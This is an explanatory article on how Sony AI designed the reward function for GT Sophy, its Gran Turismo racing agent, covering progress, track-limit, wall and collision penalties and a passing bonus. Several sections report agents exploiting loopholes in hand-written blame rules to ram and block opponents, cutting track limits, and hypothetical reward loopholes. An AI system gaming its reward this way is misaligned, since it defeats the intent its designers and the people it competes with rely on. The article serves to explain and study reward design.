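# Gran Turismo Sophy and reward design for racing etiquette

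## What GT Sophy is and how fair driving is judged

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a program that drives racing cars in Gran Turismo, Sony's series of driving simulators for the PlayStation. Sony AI, a research company Sony founded in April 2020, trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. Sony AI did not give it a racing line to follow or a list of manoeuvres. In October 2021, four copies of GT Sophy beat a team of four leading human drivers, and since 2023 players have been able to race against it in Gran Turismo 7.

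*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the main scientific account of the project, divides what a racing driver needs into car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. Racing etiquette means the partly unwritten standards of fair driving around other cars. Reinforcement learning needs a number for both speed and etiquette. The game reports lap times, but people decide whether a pass was fair by looking at it, and they often disagree.

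According to Gran Turismo's website, three Sony companies shared the work. Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the games, supplied the simulator and a programming interface to it. Sony Interactive Entertainment, the PlayStation business, supplied more than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles in its cloud gaming centres. Sony AI wrote the learning algorithms and a platform called DART that let its researchers run hundreds of experiments at once on those consoles.

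Most of the dates below come from a retrospective, Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026).

- Around 2016 Kenta Kawamoto, a researcher in Sony's R&D centre, began to explore Gran Turismo as a testbed for reinforcement learning. Much of the early effort went into connecting the game to an outside program.
- In April 2020 Sony AI took up the project with about a dozen people and, by Gran Turismo's own account, an agent that could barely hold a straight line.
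- Later that year Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported an agent that, alone on the track, beat the best lap times of over 50,000 human players.
- In January 2021 DART came online and the large experiments began.
- In March 2021 Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, described an agent that overtook the game's computer-controlled cars about as well as an experienced human.
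- On 2 July 2021 GT Sophy lost a team event to four human champions, and on 21 October it won the rematch. *Nature* published the research in February 2022.
- In February 2023 GT Sophy reached Gran Turismo 7 for a limited time, and in November 2023 it became a permanent feature. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025.

### Learning to drive from a score

Ten times a second, GT Sophy receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing things such as the car's velocity, the load on each tyre and the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track. A neural network called the policy turns the observation into an action, which sets the steering and the throttle or brake. The game moves the car accordingly. Then the reward function, a formula the designers wrote, converts the result into a single number called the reward. In its simplest form, the reward is the distance in metres that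 the car has advanced along the track since the last step, or zero if the car has left the course. At 200 km/h, the reward is about 5.6 per step.

Braking for the bend lowers that number at once, so an agent that cared only about the next tenth of a second would never brake. Training therefore maximises a sum over the future,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. GT Sophy's was 0.9896. A reward one second away (ten steps) then counts for 90% of its face value, one ten seconds away for 35%, and one thirty seconds away for about 4%.

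γ sets the weight on future reward, and it can determine whether braking for a bend scores higher than running off the road. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that one driver brakes steadily from 200 to 100 km/h over two seconds and then takes the bend at 100. Another stays flat out, runs off the course after those two seconds and earns nothing for the next three. With γ at 0.9896, braking loses about 23 discounted metres in the first two seconds and gains about 58 in the following three, so it scores higher. With γ at 0.9, the loss is about 8 and the gain about 3, so driving off the road scores higher.

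The program cannot add up rewards that have not happened yet, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict the discounted reward that will follow a possible action, given an observation. During training, the consoles run the latest version of the policy and send every step to a large store of experience, the replay buffer. A separate computer repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer and uses them to correct the critic's predictions against what actually followed, and to shift the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. After training, the policy drives without the critic.

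Sony AI calls its version of this procedure quantile regression soft actor-critic, or QR-SAC ("actor" is another word for the policy). Its critic predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action, divided into 32 slices, while a standard critic predicts only the average. Wurman and colleagues made this change to capture how much race situations can vary. They found that without it, GT Sophy would not have been faster than the best human at Lago Maggiore, one of their three tracks.

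During training, only the reward can discourage unfair driving. If shoving a rival into the gravel gains three metres and incurs no penalty, the critic will learn to rate the shove highly and the policy will learn to shove.

### The game and its controls

GT Sophy trained on Gran Turismo Sport, the PlayStation 4 game that preceded Gran Turismo 7. The game runs only on PlayStations, and for this project it ran only in real time, so Sony AI couldn't speed it up to shorten training. Sony AI partly compensated by having the program drive up to 20 cars at once on each console. Ten consoles could then produce up to 200 hours of driving per hour, enough for an agent to accumulate more than 45,000 driving hours on one track in a little over nine days.

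The program ran on a separate computer wired to the console. It made ten decisions a second, while the game updates its physics sixty times a second and serious human players' wheels and pedals can send input at that rate. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above ten.

Each of GT Sophy's decisions consisted of two numbers between −1 and 1. The first set the steering, from fully one way to fully the other. The second set the pedals, with +1 for full throttle, −1 for full braking and 0 for neither. Combining the pedals on one scale gives up little, since drivers rarely use throttle and brake together. GT Sophy could not control gear changes, traction control or brake balance. Human players can adjust all three, and experts often change gear themselves and use traction control at standing starts. GT Sophy's car followed the same physics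 as everyone else's, so it could not brake harder than a human's, though the program could learn more exactly when to brake.

GT Sophy took 23 to 30 milliseconds to read the game's state and compute a response, faster than the 200 to 250 milliseconds often quoted for professional athletes. But quick reactions do not explain its speed, because it still set superhuman lap times when Wurman and colleagues retrained it at Lago Maggiore with artificial delays of up to 250 milliseconds. Quick reactions do not keep a car out of trouble in traffic either, as the example at the end of this section shows.

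### What the sporting rules cover

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the governing body of world motorsport, has sanctioned competitions in Gran Turismo Sport and published rules for them. The set closest in time to GT Sophy's first race against human champions is the FIA's *Olympic Virtual Series* (2021), the regulations for an online event that held its final on 6 June 2021, less than a month before that race. These rules did not govern GT Sophy's races, but Polyphony Digital organised both events in the same game, and both used the Dragon Trail Seaside track.

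During overtaking, two cars count as driving parallel once at least a third of the car behind is alongside the car in front. From then on, a driver who closes the other out without leaving one car's width of space has caused an "incident", the regulations' word for anything the officials may investigate. An attacking driver also causes an incident by diving to the inside at a corner before the cars are parallel and forcing the other car to take avoiding action.

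Article 11 allows a driver to change direction only once to defend a position, but the list of incidents in article 13 describes blocking as "more than 2 direction changes". A driver who moves exactly twice therefore breaks the first rule without meeting the second description. Under article 11, a driver who has defended off the racing line and then moves back towards it should also leave a car's width at the edge of the track. Drivers may not crowd another car off the track on straights or at any stage of a corner. They also may not brake where the track does not call for it, which rules out the "brake test", in which a driver slows suddenly in front of a rival.

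The list has five entries on collisions: your car gains an advantage, or the opponent loses a position, leaves the track, spins, or suffers mechanical damage. Touching another car is not itself on the list. A computer could easily check for most of these consequences, since the game tracks every car's position at every moment. But each entry also contains the phrase "due to your collision" or "due to a collision", and the regulations include no test for whose collision it was.

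The FIA had used nearly the same list in 2019 for its Digital Cup, another Gran Turismo Sport competition, so the wording was already settled. Gran Turismo's (2026) public overview of its current World Series is even vaguer about driving conduct. It forbids "any unsportsmanlike conduct" without defining the phrase.

Alisa Devlic, a researcher on the project, said in Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset of past decisions to learn from. The fourteen pages of regulations include a one-third overlap rule that is easy to code, but they leave the harder judgement of cause to officials.

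### Stewards and penalties

In everyday online races, software judges contact between cars. Polyphony Digital tunes this software from time to time. Gran Turismo's *Online Penalty Adjustments Notice (November 13)* (2020) announced a change to how the algorithm treats light contacts and collisions, but gave no details. At championship events, human stewards review incidents and decide which driver, if any, to penalise. The Olympic regulations provided for three stewards, who could consult any video or electronic system and had discretion over whether an incident deserved a penalty.

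A good deal of contact goes unpunished. Wurman and colleagues note that racers accept a small amount of unintentional contact as normal, and that stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affects the cars just afterwards. Devlic likewise described judges watching the replay to see how a collision affected the cars involved.

Experienced stewards sometimes appear to judge similar incidents differently under these rules. GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship’s Nurburgring World Tour* compared several incidents from one weekend of top-level Gran Turismo Sport racing. In one race, a Porsche driver made an error that let an Aston Martin alongside, kept to the normal line anyway and ran the other car into the barriers. The stewards gave the Porsche driver a five-second penalty. In another race, a Lamborghini driver did essentially the same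 thing to a Corvette, with worse consequences for both drivers, but the stewards called it a racing incident and gave no penalty.

A rear-end collision from the same weekend is harder to judge. At the last corner of the final, Latkovski hit Lopez from behind and received a five-second penalty. But Lopez was unusually slow because he was saving fuel on much slower tyres, and a third driver had hit Latkovski from behind one corner earlier. GTPlanet still thought the penalty was justified. It also conceded that the stewards have telemetry that viewers and drivers can't see, which may explain some of the apparent inconsistency. Even so, anyone using stewards' decisions as the correct answers for training a program would have to account for pairs like the Porsche and the Lamborghini.

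A guilty driver may get a reprimand, extra time after the race, or a slow-down penalty during it. The game enforces slow-down penalties automatically. Gran Turismo's *Time Penalty System Update Notice* (2018) introduced up to four penalty lines on each track, each marked with a yellow arrow. When a car with a penalty reaches a line, the game slows it and blocks the throttle until the driver has served the time. During the penalty, the car becomes a "ghost" that others can pass through, but its driver has to keep off the racing line because the car turns solid again when the penalty ends. In GT Sophy's races, the game held a penalised car to 100 km/h in these zones.

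How much a driver loses depends on where the zone lies. On a straight where rivals are doing 300 km/h, a car held to 100 km/h loses about 56 metres for every second of the penalty, and then has to build its speed up again. Under the FIA's rules, stewards could give penalties of up to 99 seconds or disqualify a driver. At the Nürburgring they gave no more than five seconds for a single incident, although GTPlanet estimated that many of the victims had lost ten to fifteen.

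### A leading car brakes early

Suppose two cars are approaching a corner at 250 km/h, one a metre behind the other, and tyre grip limits each to slowing by 20 metres per second every second. The driver in front brakes slightly earlier than the driver behind expects. Within a tenth of a second, which is one decision step for GT Sophy, the car behind responds by braking as hard as it can.

The following car still hits the leading one, which has slowed by 2 metres per second in that tenth of a second. With both cars now braking at the limit, that difference in speed stays constant and closes the remaining 90 centimetres in less than half a second. The follower can avoid the collision only by steering around the leading car, if there is room, or by having left a bigger gap. The cars collide at a relative speed of only about 7 km/h, but Wurman and colleagues point out that even a small bump at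 the wrong moment can make the car in front lose control. They give this situation, in which a human brakes slightly earlier than the agent would, as an example where the agent behind would be penalised. They also remark that chess and Go have no equivalent of one player being punished for the other's poor choice.

Along with the positions and speeds of nearby cars, GT Sophy receives a contact flag, which is 1 if the cars have touched and 0 if they have not. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent could detect contact but could not tell whether it was to blame or whether the contact was bad enough for a penalty.

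Blame for the same collision can change with what led to it. If the driver in front was only braking cautiously before a real corner, the car behind is probably at fault. If the same driver had braked on an open straight, that would be a brake test, and the driver in front would be to blame. Stewards could argue for some time if a third car had pushed the follower forward just beforehand, or if the leader had been driving very slowly on poor tyres to save fuel. The collision flag is 1 in every case. Adding the speeds and positions at the instant of contact shows which car was in front and how hard the other one hit it, but these can also be identical in every case, so they don't settle who was at fault.

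Telling these stories apart requires evidence from before the contact (who moved where, and whether the corner called for braking yet) and after it (whether the struck car carried on or spun into a wall). GT Sophy's reward function compared only the game's states before and after a single step of roughly a tenth of a second. Song and colleagues had already trained their overtaking agent with the same kind of yes-or-no flag, and had penalised it for every collision regardless of fault. But its opponents were the game's built-in drivers, which follow a predefined path and presumably seldom brake unexpectedly, whereas human drivers often do.

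## Rewards for speed and overtaking

GT Sophy's reward at each step is a weighted sum of several terms, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand. Of the eight terms that Wurman and colleagues define, three penalise contact with other cars, four would make sense for a car alone on the track, and one concerns overtaking.

### Progress along the track

A driver alone on the track wants a short lap time, so the most direct reward would be a fixed cost for every step until the car finishes the lap. Fuchs and colleagues decided against using lap time because it arrives so rarely. The agent would get one informative result per lap and could hardly tell which of its many decisions had improved it. They rewarded progress instead, and GT Sophy's main reward term is the same:

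progress = l′ − l

Here l is the distance in metres along the centreline from the start of the track to the point nearest the car, and l′ is the same distance one step later. Weaving from side to side earns no reward. A car on the inside of a bend advances farther along the centreline than it drives, which is one reason racing drivers use the inside. A car cutting across the grass gains even more, so this reward stops when the car is off course.

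Wurman and colleagues also tried the fixed cost, at Lago Maggiore. Agents trained with the progress reward and the usual penalties averaged 114.47 seconds a lap, while those trained with the fixed cost took more than 130 seconds. In the first draft of the article, the team made the stronger claim that a constant cost per step "did not learn to complete the track", a sentence one of the referees quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*.

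The discount factor helps explain the failure. At GT Sophy's value of 0.9896, a reward loses half its weight in 66 steps, or about 6.6 seconds. A penalty of 1 per step that continues forever therefore adds up to about 96, and ending it by finishing a lap after 114 seconds lowers that total by less than 0.001. An agent that has never finished a lap would have to detect that difference to learn that finishing is worthwhile. With the progress reward, it can learn within one step that moving forward is better than standing still.

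### Penalties for leaving the track and hitting walls

Withholding the progress reward while a car is off the track does not remove the incentive to cut corners. As an invented example, suppose a chicane, a tight left-right sequence that forces cars to slow down, has a 200-metre centreline, and each metre of progress earns one point. A driver who follows the road at an average of 100 km/h takes 7.2 seconds and earns 200 points. A driver who cuts straight across 150 metres of grass at 250 km/h takes about 2.2 seconds and earns nothing, but can spend the remaining five seconds on the next straight at the same speed, earning 350 points. Discounting later rewards narrows the gap, but cutting the chicane still earns more.

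The off-course penalty is there to cancel that gain:

off-course penalty = −(time off course during the step) × (speed in km/h)²

GT Sophy relies on the game to detect when a car is off course, meaning that three or more tyres are out of bounds. A map of the track edges would not be enough, because the game often allows cars to use the kerbs and some of the tarmac beyond the edges.

At Sarthe, where the cars exceed 300 km/h, Wurman and colleagues calculated the off-course penalty by multiplying time off course by speed rather than by speed squared. This made the penalty for a tenth of a second off course three times as large at 300 km/h as at 100 km/h, instead of nine times. Very large penalties had made the critic's training unstable, and an agent learning to drive at Sarthe could incur many of them because the corners there are particularly easy to cut.

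At Sarthe, the off-course penalty depends on time multiplied by speed, which is distance, so the agent loses a fixed amount for every metre it drives off course, regardless of speed. With the squared formula, the penalty for crossing the same stretch of grass would be two and a half times as large at 250 km/h as at 100 km/h. Wurman and colleagues doubled the Sarthe penalty in the first and final chicanes, which they describe as difficult. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which describes a later agent for solo laps, also uses the formula without the square. It adds penalties for abrupt and inconsistent steering, which GT Sophy's original reward did not have.

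Removing the off-course penalty had opposite effects on speed at two tracks. At Lago Maggiore, the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the course limits fell from 98% to 90%. At Sarthe, according to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), the agent learned to lap faster by ignoring the track limits, but the game would have given it a 28-second penalty.

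The Sarthe result is expected on a track with easy shortcuts, but the slower laps at Maggiore are harder to explain. Perhaps running wide there loses more time than it saves, and the agent learns this sooner from the penalty than from the progress reward. The Maggiore figures are averages of only five training runs. One referee had asked for eight to sixteen, and the team replied that it could not do enough runs for the statistical confidence everyone would like. Still, 0.6 seconds is a large difference at this level, since GT Sophy beat Valerio Gallo, the fastest human at Maggiore in the July 2021 time trial, by only about 0.2 seconds.

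The wall penalty has the same form as the squared off-course penalty:

wall penalty = −(time touching a wall during the step) × (speed in km/h)²

Fuchs and colleagues had learned from their earlier agent why speed belongs in this formula. Without a wall penalty, that agent ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp curves. Their discount factor was 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for the other, so a reward lost half its weight in under four seconds, and the benefit of braking often came too late to matter much. They then tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall, but the agent ignored a small penalty and responded to a large one by braking to a standstill and staying there.

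A fixed penalty doesn't reward the agent for hitting the wall more gently. When the penalty is proportional to the square of the car's speed, halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so an agent that still hits the wall on every lap can improve its score by braking a little earlier each time. Fuchs and colleagues chose the square because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and a car that hits a wall harder also loses more speed.

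The fourth term penalises sliding:

tyre-slip penalty = −(sum over the four tyres of min(|slip ratio|, 1) × |slip angle|)

The slip ratio measures how far a wheel's rotation departs from free rolling, and the slip angle is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it travels. Because the formula multiplies the two, a wheel that spins while sliding sideways incurs a penalty, but one that locks while the car travels straight does not. Sony AI describes this term as an aid to faster learning, since the other three terms should be enough for an agent to learn from. Wurman and colleagues left it out at Sarthe.

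### Why a fast agent would rather follow

With these four terms, GT Sophy could set superhuman lap times on an empty track. Wurman and colleagues found that in traffic, the agent learned to follow the car in front if that car was fast enough. The agent earned nearly as much reward behind a fast rival as in front of one, and staying behind avoided the risk of a crash.

A pass added little to the progress reward, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. At a steady 200 km/h, all future progress rewards are worth about 534 after discounting. If the agent could go 1% faster with a clear road ahead, getting past would add about 5. A crash that stopped the car for 6.6 seconds would take away half the total, or about 267, so trying to pass would be worthwhile only if the risk of such a crash were below 2%.

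The passing bonus makes ground gained on a nearby rival valuable in itself:

passing bonus = sum over nearby rivals of (d − d′)

Here d is the distance along the centreline from the agent to the rival before the step, and d′ is the distance after it. Both are positive when the rival is ahead and negative when the rival is behind. If a rival starts 10 metres ahead and ends 5 metres behind, the rewards for the steps in between add up to 10 − (−5) = 15 units, before weighting. Passing two cars this way earns 30 units.

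Song and colleagues had introduced this formula for their overtaking agent. It rewards the agent for closing a 30-metre gap to 29, and continues to reward it for pulling away after the pass. A bonus only for completed passes would have been simpler, but an untrained agent might drive for a long time before earning one.

The bonus is symmetric, so the agent loses as much reward by falling back relative to a rival as it gains by moving ahead the same distance. If the rival in the example passes the agent again and returns to 10 metres ahead, the agent loses the 15 units. If the formula had counted only gains, the agent could have repeatedly passed a slower car and let it back through, collecting 15 units with each pass. This loophole would probably have been easy to find against the game's built-in drivers. Discounting does not reopen the loophole, because an agent in front that deliberately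 drops back loses 15 units now and can only regain them later, when they count for less. Wurman and colleagues give a second reason for the symmetry, which is that it encourages the agent to defend its position when a rival tries to pass.

Only rivals up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind count towards the bonus. Moving from 40 metres behind a rival to 20 metres ahead therefore earns roughly 60 units, and extending the lead further adds nothing to the bonus. Sony AI let the agent observe rivals farther ahead, up to 60 metres on most tracks and 75 at Sarthe. An agent 55 metres behind a rival could see the car but earned only the ordinary progress reward for closing the gap.

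A limit like this can create its own loophole. Suppose a rival moves from 39 to 41 metres ahead and then back to 39. If the formula counted only steps that ended within range, the agent would lose nothing when the rival pulled away and gain 2 units when the gap closed again, and it could repeat this all race. GT Sophy's formula counts a step if the rival was in range at either its start or its end, so both movements count and cancel out.

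Wurman and colleagues switched the passing bonus off in the first and final chicanes at Sarthe. The rule that withholds the progress reward when a car is off course does not apply to this bonus, so an agent that cut a chicane could still collect it for every car it skipped. The team also doubled the off-course penalty, but they say in their replies to the referees that GT Sophy still sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane and got a penalty, when it could have passed later in the race.

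To measure the effect of the passing bonus, Wurman and colleagues trained agents without it and entered them in races between two teams of four cars. The teams split 39 championship points, and each team scores between 10 and 29. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents with the full reward averaged 19.73 points, and agents without the passing bonus averaged 14.88. In the same comparison, no change to the training situations lowered the score as much.

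### How far ahead the rewards reach

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer who has worked on full-size automated race cars, reviewed the article for *Nature* in August 2021, when it still described the July agent. He noticed that in the race at Dragon Trail Seaside, three copies of GT Sophy had fought one another and fallen behind the cars ahead. Passing and defending both slow a car down. Gerdes wrote that an experienced driver would follow, catch up with the pack and look for a corner where the car in front was slow, rather than fight for seventh place. He thought GT Sophy had the information to learn this, but that the period over which its training rewarded passing was too short.

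The discount factor reported for the October agent supports much of this. A lap of Seaside takes about 106 seconds, and over that delay a 15-unit reward for a pass is discounted to about 0.0002 units, so a plan to watch a rival for a lap and attack on the next has practically no value. Discounting has much less effect on Gerdes's other example, sacrificing some speed into a corner to leave it faster and pass on the following straight. The benefit comes within perhaps five seconds, when a reward still has 59% of its weight. If GT Sophy failed to learn that manoeuvre, the discount factor was probably not the main reason.

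In their reply, the team agreed that GT Sophy could not yet think strategically about a race or keep track of individual opponents' weaknesses, and called it "a very tactical racer". But they gave other reasons for its trouble in July. It had been timid around other cars, poor at starts and unable to use its speed when a rival was 50 to 70 metres ahead. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces that last fault mainly to a lack of practice with cars at such distances. The team changed the training situations and won the rematch, though they acknowledged that a single race proves little statistically. In November Gerdes reviewed the new version and accepted that GT Sophy had learned real passing techniques, but he did not return to the time horizon.

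The published article describes some behaviour that fits his criticism. GT Sophy takes the first opportunity to pass on a straight, and sometimes leaves its opponent enough room to pass it back using the slipstream, the area of reduced air resistance behind a car. Suppose the agent can gain 15 units from the passing bonus now but will lose them again after 6.6 seconds. The later loss counts for half, so the immediate pass is worth 7.5 units, counting only the passing bonus. Waiting 6.6 seconds and then passing for good is also worth 7.5. If the wait is any longer, the immediate pass scores higher. At 300 km/h, a car covers about 550 metres in 6.6 seconds. Wurman and colleagues also report that GT Sophy fights to pass opponents who are about to serve a penalty, when a human might wait for them to slow down.

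Raising the discount factor would give the agent more reason to wait for later rewards. The factor would have to be about 0.99935 for a reward to keep half its weight over a whole lap of Seaside. But Fuchs and colleagues used discounting partly to make the reward signal less variable, and they warned that rewards are harder to attribute to particular actions when the agent looks further ahead. With the higher factor, the critic would have to predict a sum dominated by the next 1,500 steps or so, compared with about 100 for GT Sophy. The higher factor would still not let GT Sophy exploit a particular rival's weak corner, because its policy acts on the current observation and has no memory of where that rival was slow on the previous lap.

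## Penalties for contact with other cars

The passing bonus rewards any ground gained on a rival, including ground gained by hitting the rival's car. If the agent is one metre behind another car and bumps it into a spin, the bonus keeps growing until the spinning car is 20 metres behind. The bump therefore earns about 21 units before weighting, compared with 15 for the clean pass in the earlier example. GT Sophy needed a penalty large enough to outweigh this gain, but too large a penalty makes an agent avoid other cars altogether. The team trained agents that failed in both ways before it settled on the penalties that GT Sophy raced with.

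### A fixed penalty for any contact

The simplest penalty is a fixed negative reward whenever the agent touches another car. Sony AI used it for the first agents it tested against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital. These agents were sometimes too cautious. They braked while another car was passing them, braked too much when following one, and gave way when an opponent came close. In a competition, human drivers could have learned to exploit this by driving at the agent until it moved.

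Part of the problem was that the agent received penalties for collisions that its opponents caused. It could not control how other people drove, but it could reduce the penalties by keeping its distance, even in situations where a steward would have blamed the other driver.

To show the effect of collision penalties more clearly, Sony AI trained an agent with very large ones. Against human drivers or the built-in AI, this agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

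Pulling over can be the best policy under such a reward function. At a steady 200 km/h, as in the earlier example, all future progress is worth about 534 after discounting. Standing still for ten seconds gives up roughly 65% of that, or 347. If driving in the pack for those ten seconds carries a one-in-ten risk of contact, waiting is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 3,500, ignoring the passing bonus. Dropping back five metres gives up only 5 points of progress, so if it removes the same risk, it is worthwhile for any penalty above 50. A moderate penalty can thus produce an agent that brakes and gives way, like the early ones, without ever stopping.

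Fuchs and colleagues had fixed a similar problem with walls by scaling the penalty with the square of the car's speed. This works less well for collisions between cars. A careful enough driver can always avoid a wall, but another car can hit a driver who has done nothing wrong, and slowing down may even make the impact harder.

### Attempts to assign blame

Sony AI next tried to penalise the agent only for collisions that it caused, so that opponents could not force it off the road. One plan was to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which driver, if any, was to blame for a collision. The team did not have enough labelled collisions to do this. Its consoles could generate thousands of collisions, but someone who knows the sport would have to judge each one, and the Porsche and Lamborghini decisions at the Nürburgring suggest that even stewards would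 not always have labelled them consistently.

An agent might also have learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes during training. Suppose the classifier judged 95% of ordinary collisions correctly but consistently excused one unusual kind of contact. This would be a small flaw in a tool for reviewing human races, but an agent that practises for tens of thousands of driving hours has a good chance of discovering that contact. If it helps the agent gain ground, training will make it more frequent.

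Without the classifier, the researchers wrote rules by hand for assigning fault. They drew on the few labelled cases they had and on conversations with stewards who judge esports races. Wurman and colleagues describe these rules as instantaneous penalties based on an analysis of the situation in which the cars collided. The team tried a number of versions, but according to Sony AI, every one led to an agent that found a way to hit an opponent without incurring the penalty.

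Sony AI's account does not describe particular loopholes, but a hypothetical rule shows how one can arise. Suppose a rule penalizes whichever car is behind at the moment of contact. This discourages ramming, but an agent that has just edged half a car's length ahead can swerve across its rival's path. The rival hits it from behind and is penalized, and the agent keeps the position. If the designers add an exception for a car that has changed direction within the last second, the agent might learn to move across slightly earlier, or to brake in front of the rival without changing direction. Designers have to spend time writing each exception, while the agent searches for new gaps as part of its ordinary training.

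When Wurman and colleagues tried to assign blame for collisions more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Even a perfect blame rule might not have fixed this. Human drivers have good reason to avoid collisions that would be someone else's fault, because a blameless driver can still end up in the gravel. An agent with a perfect blame rule would also lose progress if a collision slowed it down, but it would lose nothing from a blameless contact that left it unharmed, so it would have little reason to leave room for another driver's mistake.

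### The test before the July race

Just over a week before the July 2021 event, Sony AI raced its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked too aggressively when an opponent tried to pass. The feedback was that agents like these would be thrown out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

Sony AI attributes the ramming and blocking to loopholes in the handwritten rules, which would explain both. Ramming benefits the agent if the rules miss some ways of hitting a car ahead. The agent can also benefit from blocking if the rules blame the driver behind for running into it, since it then either keeps its place or gets hit without being penalised.

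The main fix was to stop making every collision penalty depend on fault. The new reward function had a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for especially bad contact. Sony AI also changed some of the training algorithm's settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best. Wurman and colleagues report that training an agent to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 consoles, so a week allowed for about one round of training, though the team could train many agents at once.

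GT Sophy, which had earlier been too rough for an exhibition race, got through the July event without being disqualified, but it was not yet confident in traffic. In Nature's review file, the team acknowledges that at one point in the race at Sarthe the agent slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the four human drivers, pass. Peter Wurman, who managed the project, later said in Sony AI's retrospective that it was not easy to make GT Sophy confident enough to hold its line and also respectful of its opponents.

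### The three final penalties

The team made small changes to the rewards between July and October. The formulas that Wurman and colleagues published include three penalties for contact. The reward function multiplies each penalty by its own weight and adds the results.

The any-collision penalty applies on all three tracks:

any-collision penalty = −1 if the agent is in contact with another car, otherwise 0

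This penalty does not depend on fault, speed or position. Touching two cars in the same step incurs the same penalty as touching one. But the reward function runs ten times a second, so if the game's contact flag stays on while two cars press against each other for half a second, the agent receives the penalty five times.

The rear-end penalty also applies on every track:

rear-end penalty = −(sum of |v − vᵢ|² over every car i that is in contact with the agent and ahead of it)

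Here v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's. Both are vectors, with direction as well as speed, so two cars that meet at an angle can have a large difference in velocity even if they are moving at the same speed. Wurman and colleagues added this term because hitting a car from behind was one of the more common ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a penalty from the stewards. They squared the difference to discourage hard impacts more strongly.

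Like the squared off-course penalty, this one can destabilise the critic's training, since a hit at 30 metres per second brings a penalty of 900 units before weighting. Wurman and colleagues therefore used gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits how much any one batch of experience can change the critic. The critic still learns that a violent crash is very bad, but a batch containing one cannot undo everything else it has learned.

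The unsporting-collision penalty exists only at Sarthe:

unsporting-collision penalty = −1 if the contact is of a listed kind, otherwise 0

The extra penalty applies when the agent runs into the back of an opponent or sideswipes one on a straight, and to any collision in a bend unless an opponent runs into the back of the agent. Sarthe's high speeds and technical difficulty made it particularly hard to train an agent to avoid collisions there. When Wurman and colleagues raised the any-collision penalty, the agent became very timid. The extra penalty let them penalize contacts that were probably the agent's fault more heavily without increasing the penalty for being hit from behind.

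The following table sets out which penalties the agent incurs in four kinds of contact.

| Contact | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs into the back of a rival on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sideswipes a rival on a straight | Yes | If the rival is ahead | Yes |
| The agent and a rival touch side by side in a bend | Yes | If the rival is ahead | Yes |
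| A rival runs into the back of the agent | Yes | No | No |

The rear-end and unsporting penalties still assign blame roughly, based on position and type of contact. The rear-end formula counts a rival as ahead if it is farther along the centreline, even by half a metre. If that rival swerves into the agent, the agent incurs the rear-end penalty even though neither car hit the other from behind. The formula also makes no exception for a rival who brakes for no reason. In the earlier example, where the leader brakes slightly early for a corner, the follower hits it at 2 metres per second and incurs a rear-end penalty of 4 units. The penalty would be the same if the leader had deliberately brake-tested the follower.

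### A touch, a hit and a gained place

The weights, which Wurman and colleagues set separately for each of the three tracks, determine how these penalties compare with the rewards for driving fast and passing. Write A for the weight of the any-collision penalty, R for that of the rear-end penalty and U for that of the unsporting-collision penalty. Suppose the agent runs into the back of a rival on a straight and the contact lasts for one step. With velocities in metres per second, the costs are

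- at a closing speed of 1 m/s: A + R (plus U at Sarthe)
- at a closing speed of 10 m/s: A + 100R (plus U at Sarthe)

The speed-dependent part of the penalty is a hundred times as large for the hard hit, while the fixed part, A, is the same. For a very light touch, nearly all of the penalty comes from A.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some default weights for a later agent in Gran Turismo 7. Progress has a weight of 1, and the passing bonus and a penalty for the squared difference in velocity each have a weight of 0.5. These are not the 2021 agent's weights, but the terms are similar enough for an example. With these weights, the penalty for the touch at 1 m/s is 0.5 points, equal to half a metre of progress. The penalty for the hit at 10 m/s is 50 points, equal to 50 metres of progress. A car at 200 km/h covers that distance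 in 0.9 seconds.

If contact lets the agent complete a pass that it could not have made cleanly, moving from 10 metres behind the rival to 5 metres ahead, it earns 15 units of passing bonus, worth 7.5 points. Leaving aside discounting and any speed the agent loses in the impact, the hard hit results in a net loss of 42.5 points, but the light touch gains 7. With only the speed-dependent penalty, the agent gains points from any contact below about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) that wins it the place.

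A bump at that speed may be enough to make a driver lose control in a fast bend. The squared penalty depends on how hard the cars collide, not on what happens to the other car afterwards. The fixed penalty partly makes up for this. If A is 5 points, the agent gains from the same pass only when the contact is below 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. If A is 7.5 or more, the penalty for any contact outweighs the reward for gaining the place.

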